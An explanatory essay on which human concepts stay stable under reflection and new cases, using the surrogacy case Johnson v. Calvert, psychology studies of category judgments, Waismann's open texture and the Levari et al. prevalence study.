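# Stable and Unstable Concepts: Which Human Concepts Survive Reflection and New Cases

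## What would make a concept unproblematic?

A concept is what a person uses to sort things under a word, such as "fish" or "fair". Some concepts, such as "triangle", give almost no trouble. People who have learned what a triangle is pick out the same figures, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would change this. Other concepts, such as morality, justice and happiness, divide well-informed people who share a language and agree on most of the facts. Much work in philosophy, psychology and law bears on this difference, mostly under other headings such as vagueness, natural kinds or contested concepts. "Unproblematic" is a loose label for concepts like "triangle", and it needs a test before anyone can say which concepts it applies to.

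The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "triangle" is all triangles. Sometimes a definition determines the extension. The cognitive scientists Medin and Rips imagine a person whose concept of a triangle is the definition "a closed geometric form having three sides". But the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that psychologists found satisfying definitions for very few concepts, and that people sort things by typical features, remembered examples and partial theories. He also distinguishes what a person sorts under a word from what the person's concept correctly refers to. Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in a muscle sorts wrongly, but on this view still has the concept of arthritis. So two people can share a concept and still sort differently if one of them is misinformed.

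A boundary case is a thing that existing use of a concept does not clearly include or exclude. Many boundary cases come from vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary along a known scale. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a man 180 cm in height, because the meaning of "tall" does not settle whether he is tall. Other boundary cases come from open texture, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's name for the possibility that an unforeseen kind of case will arise for which a concept has no rule. Writers draw the line between vagueness and open texture in different places, and Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, take no position on whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. The distinction is useful in practice because anyone can make "tall" precise by picking a cutoff height, whereas a gap left by open texture has to be noticed before anyone can fill it.

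The word "mother" developed such a gap. Shapiro and Roberts take the example from a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn, who observed that "mother" is not vague. For most of history, speakers could assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. There were always adoptive mothers and stepmothers, but even then speakers could assume that the egg and the pregnancy belonged to one woman. Then doctors learned to fertilise eggs in the laboratory and place the embryo in a different woman.

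### The stability test

A concept is stable if people who have it agree now about what falls under it, would still agree after learning more, and would agree about new kinds of case when these arise. Let v(i, x, K) be person i's verdict on case x with knowledge K, where the verdict may be yes, no or undecided. The case x is a kind of case, such as a woman who bears a child from another woman's egg, rather than a particular woman. Not knowing who gave birth to whom therefore doesn't count against the stability of the concept of a mother.

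The test has a strict and a weak reading. On the strict reading, everyone gives the same verdict and nobody ever has to change it:

v(i, x, K) = v(j, x, K′) for all people i and j, every case x, and every K′ that includes K.

The weak reading allows people to change their minds, provided that they would all end up in the same place. For every case x there must be some body of knowledge K* such that

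v(i, x, K) = v(j, x, K) for all people i and j, whenever K includes K*.

Any concept that passes the strict reading also passes the weak one, but the reverse need not be true. The psychologist James Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, remarks that many psychology undergraduates seem to believe that spiders are insects. A student who learns some zoology and drops the belief has changed a verdict, so "insect" fails the strict reading. On the weak reading, the change doesn't count against the concept if everyone who learns the zoology makes the same correction.

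Both readings depend on which people i and j stand for. These cannot include people who have never encountered the concept. But if a concept's defender may say that anyone who disagrees does not really have it, every concept passes the test. Shea's example of the arthritis patient helps to rule this out, because people can be badly wrong about a thing and still be thinking about it.

### A court has to choose

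Egg donation was a milder new case for "mother" than gestational surrogacy. The two are biologically alike, since in both one woman supplies the egg and another carries the child, but the women's intentions differ. In egg donation, the woman who carries the child means to raise it, whereas in gestational surrogacy she has agreed to hand it over to the woman who supplied the egg, who means to raise it.

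In January 1990, Crispina Calvert and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed to carry an embryo formed from their egg and sperm and to give up all parental rights in return for $10,000. Crispina had undergone a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. Relations broke down during the pregnancy, both sides sued, and Johnson gave birth in September. A 1975 California statute, drafted without surrogacy in mind, let a woman establish that she was a child's "natural mother" by proving that she had given birth, and it also admitted genetic evidence. Johnson had given birth and Crispina had the genetic evidence, but state law allowed each child only one natural mother.

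In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), six of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California found for Calvert. The majority held that when one woman provides the egg and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child to raise as her own. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), no American court had previously chosen between two such women.

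The case is useful here because people who agreed about the biology gave several different answers about who the mother was. Johnson argued that giving birth made her the mother. The court of appeal had found for Calvert in 1991 based on the blood test, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate*. The American Civil Liberties Union urged the justices to find that the child had two mothers, and they declined. Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, divided motherhood into genetic, gestational and social parts and thought that both women had substantial claims. She would have had the case decided by the child's best interests, but did not say which woman that would favour.

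The majority quoted a legal scholar, John Hill, on an old Latin maxim that gestation demonstrates the mother. Hill pointed out that the maxim is ambiguous. It could mean that carrying a child makes a woman its mother, or only that carrying a child is conclusive evidence of a genetic tie. As long as every pregnant woman carried a child from her own egg, both rules picked out the same woman, so no one had reason to ask which rule people were following. People really did agree about who was a mother, but their agreement didn't settle that question.

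Agreement about a single case can mislead in the same way. The court of appeal and the supreme court both named Calvert as the natural mother. But the appeal court read the statute as requiring a woman to show first, by blood test, that she is the natural mother, which would seem to count against a woman who bears a child from a donated egg. The supreme court added in a footnote that in such a case the birth mother, who intends to raise the child, is the natural mother. The two criteria pick out the same woman in the surrogacy case but apparently different women in egg donation, so the test has to range over every x and not just the one at hand.

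The British Parliament chose a different rule for surrogacy. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the woman who carries a child after assisted reproduction, "and no other woman", is its mother. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this continues a 1990 rule and applies wherever the treatment took place, and motherhood can be transferred only through adoption or a court's parental order. The British and Californian rules therefore identify the same mother in egg donation but different mothers in the case of Johnson and Calvert.

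Judges and legislators are not a sample of ordinary speakers, so their disagreement is imperfect evidence of how ordinary speakers use the concept. A court must decide who gets the child, whereas an ordinary speaker can say that each woman is the mother in a way, without choosing between them. Still, the disagreement looks too deep to be a product of courtroom procedure, and Kennard found little consensus in the scholarly writing on how to decide parentage in such cases.

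On the strict reading, "mother" fails as soon as surrogacy arrives, because people with the same information give different verdicts. The weak reading is harder to apply because nobody has to specify K* in advance, so no amount of present disagreement strictly refutes the claim that a concept is weakly stable. The majority in *Johnson v. Calvert* complained that the record held little data on how surrogacy affects the people involved, and a defender of "mother" could say, perhaps correctly, that everyone would converge if they had such data. The strongest evidence against a concept is disagreement among people who already share the facts that seem to bear on the case. The disagreement in *Johnson* comes fairly close to that, at least as regards the biology.

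### Vague but stable

A stable concept can be vague, because the test counts "undecided" as a verdict. Suppose that everyone calls a man of 200 cm tall, denies that a man of 160 cm is tall, and is undecided about a man of 180 cm. Then v is the same for everybody, so "tall" is stable. Recognizing borderline cases can even be part of knowing a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* presents an argument that a pupil who sees no borderline cases of "noonish" has not yet mastered the suffix "-ish".

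Real vague words may not behave so tidily. The border of the undecided region is usually unclear too. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. The encyclopedia also cites work by the philosopher Diana Raffman in which a minority of fluent speakers drew a sharp line between yellow and orange, where others presumably would have hesitated. Égré notes that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will apply "old" differently. Many vague concepts therefore probably fall short of full agreement, but the cause is disagreement about which cases are undecided, not the existence of such cases.

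The same point applies to "mother". Blackburn thought it fruitless to ask which of the women is the "real" mother, because the term is not suited to the new circumstances. If everybody took his advice and answered "undecided", the concept would be stable. The litigants and judges did not answer that way, and they hardly could have, because they had a child to place.

### The trouble with stipulation

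A concept can pass easily if someone invents a word, attaches an exact rule to it, and requires everyone who uses the word to follow the rule. If "g-mother" means whoever carried the child to term, people will agree about who the g-mother is in surrogacy cases, and learning more won't change that. The British statute works in a similar way for legal purposes, so nobody applying it has to wonder who the mother is in a case like Johnson and Calvert.

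A riddle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what is wrong with counting this as success. If someone cuts off one of a two-headed man's heads, has the man been decapitated? A speaker can define "decapitate" as "remove a head" and answer yes, but this changes the subject to something that only sounds like decapitation. Similarly, someone who asks which woman is the mother and is told that Johnson is the g-mother learns nothing that was in doubt.

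So the test must also require that the concept that passes is still the concept people had, which is hard to judge. Hampton thinks that social concepts can keep their identity through small continuous changes, as rugby does when its officials amend the rules for safety, whereas the schoolboy who is supposed to have picked up a football and run with it made a new game necessary. Another guide is how many settled verdicts a revision preserves. The British and Californian rules both preserve many, since under either rule the mother in an ordinary pregnancy is the woman everyone would have named anyway. Each rule has a fair claim to continue the old concept, but they conflict. The added condition excludes "g-mother", which passes the original test too easily, but it does not decide between the two rules.

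Shapiro and Roberts list some things a community can do when an unexpected case arrives. It can decide the case, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". They add that some open texture can remain afterwards. Mitochondrial donation already illustrates this for "mother". Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a little DNA of their own. When the mitochondria in a fertilised egg would pass on a disease, doctors can move the egg's nuclear genome into a donor's fertilised egg from which they have removed the nuclear genome. The child gets nuclear DNA from its parents and mitochondrial DNA mostly from the donor. The United Kingdom legalised the procedure in 2015. By July 2025 its fertility regulator, the HFEA (2025), had approved 35 patients for it, and Newcastle Hospitals had announced eight babies born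 to seven women.

The phrase "the woman who produced the egg" looked exact enough in 1993, but it could now refer to either of two women. A working group of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded in *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* that the mitochondrial donor is not a "second mother", either biologically or legally. According to the Council, one member, the geneticist Frances Flinter, gave as a reason that only 0.1 per cent of the child's DNA comes from the donor. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* likewise exclude the donor, for the purposes of one section of the main Act, from the people who might have counted as the child's parent. The conclusion seems sensible, but if 0.1 per cent is too little, a larger share might be enough, and Flinter's reason does not settle how much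 larger. A case that nobody foresaw has therefore made "genetic mother" look slightly vague as well.

"Triangle" appears to be free of all this. Its definition already covers figures that nobody has drawn, and people do not have to replace the concept to classify them. In *Vagueness*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2018) writes that one has to look to logic and mathematics to find precise terms. But a concept can be vague and stable, like "tall", or precise and unstable, like "mother", so her remark does not settle where to find stable concepts. It remains open whether any concept outside mathematics can pass the test, even on the weak reading, and still be the concept that people had.

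## How far do people agree on everyday concepts?

The first part of the stability test is whether people agree now. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, mostly with ordinary nouns such as "fruit", "furniture" and "vehicle". The older view in psychology, called the classical theory, was that a concept is a definition, a list of features that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. Hampton gives an example from his jury service in a London court. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jurors had to be sure that the accused had possessed the property, that it had previously been stolen, and that the accused knew this. If "fruit" worked like that, people who had learned the definition could disagree about whether olives are fruit only if they disagreed about what olives are like.

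Many everyday words don't seem to have a rule for what belongs in the category. For his doctoral research, Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category words, using seven different questions. Only half of the words had features that could supply such a rule, and the interviewees could not identify those features.

The main rival to the classical theory is prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis applied to everyday categories in the mid-1970s. On this theory a concept represents what members of a category tend to have in common, and a thing belongs if it is similar enough to that. Hampton, in *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, describes a simple version in which a person gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a thing has, and compares the total with a threshold. Person i then counts x as a member when

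w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) ≥ t,

where f(x) is 1 if x has the feature and 0 if not, the w's are i's weights, and t is i's threshold. The features of "sport" might include being competitive, requiring training and involving physical exertion. Tennis has all of these and passes on almost any weighting, whereas chess lacks one and may pass for some people but not for others. So the theory predicts agreement about typical members and disagreement near the threshold. It also predicts that people will sometimes disagree with themselves, if their weights or thresholds shift a little from day to day.

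### Better and worse even numbers

Some of the early evidence for prototypes came from people's ratings of how well a member fits their idea of a category. Rosch and Mervis noted that people can make these ratings reliably. People consider chairs better examples of furniture than televisions, for instance. Such ratings don't by themselves show that membership comes in degrees, or that "furniture" has no sharp boundary.

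*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed why this doesn't follow. *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality* (Walkington, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) reports that educated adults call 400 a "better" even number than 798. But a whole number is even if it is divisible by two, so 798 is just as even as 400. The ratings measure typicality, or how representative a thing seems of its class, and even a class with an exact definition can have more and less typical members. Hampton makes the same point about British citizens.

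Typicality does not have to reflect the definition. Walkington and colleagues asked mathematicians and middle school students to rate numbers and shapes on how common they are in everyday life and on how likely it is that what is true of them is true of others. The mathematicians distinguished between the two. An equilateral triangle, for example, is familiar but has special properties that most triangles lack. The students mostly gave similar ratings on both. Some learners also make mistakes about membership, taking a long, thin triangle for a "stick" rather than a triangle. They can use the definition to correct this mistake, but someone who wonders whether a television is furniture has no comparable definition to consult.

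Judgments of membership and typicality also differ outside mathematics. In one of Hampton's studies, people rated whales higher for typicality as fish than for membership in the category, and the reverse was true of seahorses. They apparently deferred to biology when judging membership and relied on resemblance when judging typicality. Studies of whether people agree on what falls under a concept therefore need to ask about membership directly.

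### Are bookends furniture?

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 Princeton undergraduates decide twice whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, and they gave the same answers both times. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) reports that the sessions were some weeks apart and that the share of people answering yes varied smoothly across the items from none to all, with no gap between members and non-members.

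These changes of mind are a problem for the test, because the expression v(i, x, K) makes sense only if a person with a given body of knowledge has one verdict on a case. The students presumably learned nothing important about bookends in those weeks, yet some of them gave both verdicts. "Furniture" therefore fails the test on the strict reading. It probably fails on the weak reading too, since everyone already knows what bookends are for and where people keep them, and it is hard to think of a further fact that would lead everyone to the same answer.

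The students had to say yes or no, but the stability test also allows "undecided". Perhaps all of them were undecided about bookends and picked an answer because they had to. In that case "furniture" would be vague but stable.

The 2012 experiments by Hampton and colleagues come close to testing this reply. In the first, 32 students judged 150 statements and judged them again a week later. Half of the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could answer that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not sure either way, and were told to use the "not sure" answer freely. If people know which cases are unclear to them, they should choose "not sure" for those cases, and their confident answers should change less over the week than the first group's answers.

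Letting students answer "unsure" made them more consistent about general knowledge but not about category membership. Consistency between the two sessions was 82% with two answers and 90% with three for general knowledge, and 82% and 81% for category membership. Because it is harder to repeat one of three answers than one of two, the researchers compared "sure it's true" with everything else, and then "sure it's false" with everything else. Students who were unsure about a fact said so again 80% of the time, but students who were unsure whether something belonged to a category repeated that answer only about half the time.

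A second experiment, with 62 students, 132 items and a gap of two weeks, gave the same result for categories. Consistency was 83.2% when students had two answers to choose from and 83.6% when they had three. Judgments that an item was "definitely" a member were no more stable than judgments that it was a member. Hampton and colleagues explain this with the threshold model. Asking for certainty raises the threshold, but a person's sense of how similar chess is to other sports varies as much as before, so items near the new threshold cross it just as easily.

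The researchers deliberately chose many borderline items, so 83% is not an estimate of how consistent people are about everyday things in general. They also compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, not with other people's. Still, if the cases each person is undecided about change from one fortnight to the next, people can hardly all be undecided about the same cases, unless their answers happen to change in the same way. This makes it unlikely that words like "sport" and "fruit" are vague but perfectly stable.

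### A machine that is also a vehicle

People's answers can also change with the wording of a question. When Hampton asked people whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% agreed. In another group, 82% agreed that a lift is a machine that is also a vehicle. Anything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Similarly, 80% of one group judged a desk lamp to be furniture, while 74% of another agreed that it is a household appliance that is not furniture.

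These answers came from different groups, so they don't show that any one person was inconsistent. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) describes an experiment in which people contradicted their own earlier answers. Thirty-six people judged which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They put 25% of the activities they had called games but not sports into the combined category, and 54% of those they had called sports but not games. Forgetfulness or carelessness should produce errors in both directions, but people left out only 11% of the activities they had placed in both categories.

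In Hampton's explanation, people pool the features of the two concepts. Suppose "sport" and "game" have three features each, and an activity needs at least two of a concept's features to belong to it. If people pool the six features and require four, an activity with three sport features and one game feature belongs to the combined concept, even though it has too few game features to be a game.

One possible defence is that "vehicle" takes on a slightly different meaning next to "machine", and that each meaning is stable. Hampton himself thinks that the context changes the concept. But if the concept changes whenever the surrounding words do, it is difficult to say which version people are supposed to share.

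### Ten to thirty variants

We might expect people to agree more about words like "penguin" than about borderline cases like bookends and lifts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many different concepts people attach to such words. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and saw 36 pairs of the other animals or politicians, choosing the one in each pair that was more similar to the target. Every pair appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

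The paper reports that agreement between people averages 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and interprets this as the chance that two random people agree. That interpretation can't be quite right, because if a proportion p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. With around 90 people per target, an average of 33% is impossible, so the figure must measure something else. The main results do not depend on this figure.

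They come from a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model starts with a preference for few groups. Before it uses any answers, it gives a division of n people into groups of sizes x₁, …, xₖ the probability

(x₁ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

This probability is 9!/10!, or one in ten, for ten people in one group, and 1/10!, or less than one in three million, for ten people in ten separate groups. People's answers therefore have to differ a good deal before the model puts them in separate groups. To allow for noise, the model also sets the chance that two members of a group match at 88%, the rate at which people matched their own answers.

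The model sorted up to about 100 people per word into 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues then estimated how many groups they had missed, using a method ecologists use to count unseen species. If many groups in a sample have only one member, the sample probably missed others. In its basic form, the method adds about f₁²/(2f₂) groups, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

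In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each adjective applied. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

The exact count is uncertain because it depends partly on the number of questions in the questionnaire. Marti and colleagues expect that more questions would reveal more variants, so they regard their estimate as conservative. The finding that people's answers differ in stable ways is more secure.

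People were also mostly unaware of these differences. For each answer in the first experiment, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%, and raised their guesses only for answers that nearly everyone gave. So a person's feeling that everyone shares their concept is weak evidence that everyone does.

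### Concepts or beliefs?

It is less clear that these are differences in the concept of a penguin. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* points out that no one confuses penguins with albatrosses. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, told the magazine that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. They have different beliefs about the same birds, which weighing a penguin would settle, but the stability test is about which birds count as penguins.

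Disagreement about whether seals are graceful is harder to settle by measurement, but it might come from different ideas of gracefulness. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their feature task, but add that on some theories the features a person links to a word are part of its meaning. Hampton describes a similar choice about someone who thinks snakes are slimy. This person can pick out snakes, but depending on the theory has either the wrong concept of a snake or the right concept and a false belief.

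Differences in similarity judgments have another possible source. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found that some people compare animals mainly by biological class, while others give more weight to features such as habitat. In a group of 80 people, those who relied more on class for animals also tended to do so for artefacts such as trains and vases, with a modest correlation of 0.33. So part of the variation seems to reflect a general habit of comparison and has little to do with penguins. Someone who thinks a seal is more like a penguin than like a whale, because seals and penguins both live in cold water, may still know what a seal is. The habit does have some effect on communication, since pairs of people with different habits did worse in a task in which one directed the other.

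Duan and Lupyan also describe a case in which people do count different things. An American survey includes the question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" When other researchers asked people how they had understood it, 23% had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54% had counted a cigarette after a single puff. About half had included only smoke they inhaled. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give different answers without either lacking a fact about tobacco. Across 37 concepts that those researchers studied, only 51% of respondents accepted the most popular interpretation. This is stronger evidence against the stability of everyday concepts than the disagreement about penguins, because it concerns what falls under the word.

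Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate unclear cases from differences between people. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, with each person changing one feature and passing the face on. Another 684 people then rated the results. The raters disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion. But their ratings of how well "happy" fitted a face varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. However, these ratings were on a sliding scale, and two people can both call a face happy but disagree about how happy it is, much as they can agree that 798 is even but disagree about how good an example of an even number it is.

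The most recent study, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026), asked 125 people, most of them not native English speakers, to define nine words in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned each definition into a list of numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings got similar lists. Each word's "sharedness" score was based on the average similarity between two people's definitions of it. Scores ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", with "game" at 0.789 and "rose" at 0.846. Natural things did not score higher than artefacts or social inventions such as chess, but the comparison is rough because the study used only one word for each combination of domain and level of generality.

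Scores around 0.8 show less agreement than they seem to, because comparing definitions of a rose with definitions of a jacket would give about 0.67 on the same scale. People can also define a plant in different words while agreeing on which things are plants. Durstewitz and Buehler themselves distinguish a concept from a person's private understanding of it, which can be partial or mistaken.

Differences in private understanding matter more if they lead people to sort things differently, either now or when a new case appears, as surrogacy did for "mother". The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Hampton and Alessia Passanisi found that students who agreed about which members of a category were typical were no more likely than others to agree about which features were important. A later study, which Hampton co-wrote, found that the features a person listed or endorsed predicted that person's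 own verdicts about membership better than they predicted other people's. Durstewitz and Buehler found a smaller effect of the same kind. They showed people pairs of descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and an orchid in a pot, and asked which better matched their understanding of a word. A person's own definition predicted their choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for another person's definition.

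## Why do new cases unsettle concepts that seemed clear?

Two people with different ideas of what a penguin is can sort birds the same way for years, because they never meet a bird they would classify differently. A new kind of case can reveal the difference. It can also show that nobody had a rule for such cases, which is the possibility that interested Waismann.

### The cat that grew

Waismann introduced open texture in *Verifiability* (1945). His German phrase meant "porosity of concepts", and William Kneale, a colleague at Oxford, suggested the English name. According to Ogleznev's *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (2022), Waismann was arguing against phenomenalism, the view that statements about material things can be translated into statements about sense experience. On that view, "There is a cat next door" is equivalent to some list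 of things a person would see, hear and feel if they went next door.

Waismann imagines going next door, seeing a cat, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or it dies and comes back to life. He could call it a cat with extraordinary properties, or he could say that a new species has appeared. Nobody has had to choose between these descriptions before. For Shapiro and Roberts, this counts as open texture only if the established use of "cat" and the facts about the animal both leave the question open.

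Waismann's other well-known example is gold. Chemists can identify gold by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off, and this test seems exact. But a substance might look like gold, pass all the chemical tests for gold, and also emit a new sort of radiation. Waismann imagines someone objecting that such things do not happen, and he replies, "Quite so; but they might happen".

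A longer definition doesn't remove the problem. Thirty yes-or-no properties allow over a billion combinations, and people have met very few of them. A rule can cover cases that nobody has inspected, as the rule for even numbers does, but the list of properties that might matter has no natural end. The lengths of a triangle's three sides fix everything else about its shape, whereas any description of a cat leaves room for another detail that might turn out to be important. Before radioactivity was discovered in 1896, nobody could have said whether a metal had to be free of it to count as gold. Ogleznev argues that we cannot conclusively verify statements about cats because our definition of "cat" is incomplete, and that the definition is incomplete because our descriptions of things in the world always are.

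*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. For example, a person might hesitate to call the giant animal a cat only because they don't know what it is, and a vet might be able to tell them. Open texture is the hesitation that remains after the vet has reported. Only this kind counts against "cat" on the weak reading of the stability test, since the vet's report would resolve the other kind. The same doubt applies to the gold example, since chemists now define gold by its atomic number and could examine the strange substance's nuclei.

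The examples are also extravagant, as Zeifert remarks in *Rethinking Hart*. Another involves a friend who disappears. Milder cases are common. Ogleznev discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars and trucks, but it is unclear whether it covers a Segway or a hoverboard. Waismann thought that most, but not all, empirical concepts have open texture. Vecht (2020) argues in *Open texture clarified* that every concept has it except those that mathematicians define algebraically.

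### Closing the gap by decree

To close the gap, someone can add a catch-all clause to the definition. One such clause would count anything with the listed marks of gold as gold, whatever else it does. Another would exclude anything with a property never before found in gold. Either clause settles the case of the radiating substance, even if nobody foresaw the radiation.

However, the two clauses lead to opposite answers, and past use of the word "gold" does not support one over the other. Weitz (1956), a philosopher of art, wrote in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* that people can close empirical concepts only by arbitrarily stipulating the range of their use. Such a stipulation replaces the original concept with a different one, as "g-mother" did. *The Problem of Open Texture in Mathematics* (2024) accepts that something similar happens even in formal proofs, where stipulated definitions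 are final only because they do not capture the concept people started with.

A catch-all clause can also lead to verdicts that nobody would accept. Suppose better instruments showed that all gold faintly emits the new radiation. The second clause would then imply that gold had never existed. People would drop the clause before accepting this, so it can't have been the rule they were following.

The words in a catch-all clause can also be unclear in new cases. Shapiro and Roberts note, about Waismann's attempt to define "analytic", that a definition is no more precise than its least precise word. If a cat is defined as any animal with certain marks, whatever else it does, people still have to decide whether a thing that returns from the dead is an animal. They can add a catch-all clause to the definition of "animal" too, but that clause will contain other words that can be unclear in the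 same way.

A rule can become less useful when people protect it against every possible surprise. In Waismann's example, rods a and b match when laid side by side, and so do b and c, but a is always slightly shorter than c. Someone can keep the rule that two rods equal in length to a third are equal to each other by insisting that some force is distorting the rods. But they can then no longer use the rule to predict what will happen when two rods are laid side by side, which was much of the reason for having it.

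A more modest clause would make every unforeseen case "undecided". If everyone adopted it and agreed about which cases were unforeseen, the concept would be stable in the way "tall" can be. Waismann's argument therefore doesn't prove that "cat" is unstable, but it does show why the test's third demand, agreement about new kinds of case, is hard to meet. When people have to decide, as the judges did in *Johnson v. Calvert*, their shared use of the word doesn't make them decide alike. Shapiro and Roberts think this matters little for communication, which only requires a word to be clear in the situations where people actually use it, as "cat" is for now.

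### When features come apart

A new case can also divide people who do have rules, if the rules differ but have always given the same answers. Suppose that one person applies a word to whatever has feature A and another applies it to whatever has feature B. They agree about a thing when it has both features or neither:

P(agree) = P(A and B) + P(neither A nor B).

If the two features coincide in 99% of cases, the two people agree about 99% of cases. Now suppose that the world changes and the features become independent, with A present in a share p of cases and B in a share q. The formula becomes

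P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is one half when each feature is present half of the time. Neither person has changed their rule, but they now agree no more often than two people tossing coins.

The exact level of agreement depends on how common the features are. If each is present in 90% of cases, agreement falls only to 82%. It can also fall well below one half, because new cases are often puzzling when they have one feature and lack the other, and the two people never agree about those cases. In gestational surrogacy, for example, the woman who gives birth is never the one who produced the egg.

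The two people would have had trouble discovering the difference earlier. If they had compared their verdicts on twenty ordinary cases, the chance of finding no disagreement would have been 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they had found one, they would probably have dismissed it as a mistake. Hampton's students often changed even their own answers about borderline cases, so a 1% difference between two people would be easy to miss. And if the features had coincided in every case, no number of comparisons would have revealed the difference. High agreement about familiar cases is therefore poor evidence that people share a rule.

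Learning more can resolve the disagreement if the second person only ever treated B as a sign of A, because they will stop relying on B once they see that one can occur without the other. The old maxim that gestation demonstrates the mother could be read as treating gestation as only a sign. But if the second person thinks B is what makes the word apply, further facts won't help, because both people already know that the new thing has one feature and lacks the other. Many people may not know which way they treat B, because they have never had a reason to ask.

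The philosopher Mark Wilson, best known for *Wandering Significance* (2006), tells a story in which people's first encounter with a new thing determines whether they apply an old word to it. The inhabitants of an isolated island have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, an aeroplane flies over, they call it a great silver bird, and they count aeroplanes as birds from then on. In the other, they first find an aeroplane on the ground in the jungle, with people living in it, and call it a house. When they later see aeroplanes in the air, they deny that these are birds. In both versions, the islanders believe they are using their word for birds as they always have.

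Neither group is mistaken by the standard of the island's earlier usage. Large things that flew had always been animals, so nobody had needed to decide whether flying was enough to make something a bird. After some years, the islanders in the two versions could know the same facts about aeroplanes and still disagree about whether they are birds. This is a problem for the test's second requirement, that people agree after learning more. The expression v(i, x, K) does not include the order in which a person learned things, but here the verdict depends on that order.

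A survey of the islanders would not reveal this, because in either version it would show complete agreement both before and after the aeroplane came. They agree partly because they all met the aeroplane in the same way. People on a second island who spoke the same language but happened to meet it differently would have settled on the other answer.

The story is invented. Real islanders might withdraw the word "house" the first time they saw one take off, or coin a new word. The story shows that the order in which people meet cases could decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

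### When blue dots become rare

Experimental evidence indicates that the cases people have already seen affect how they judge the next one, even when it is not a new kind of case. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, this share was also half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards.

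The first group judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. The second group was more likely to call the same mid-range colours blue at the end than at the beginning, although they had learned nothing new about those colours.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect, but it persisted when they told 39 students beforehand whether blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the drop sudden. In a study with 91 students, some were told to judge a colour the same way each time it appeared, and others were given the same instruction and offered a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the shift relative to the stable group was 22.0 without instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus seems to have reduced the shift somewhat, but did not eliminate it.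 When blue dots became more common instead, the boundary moved in the opposite direction.

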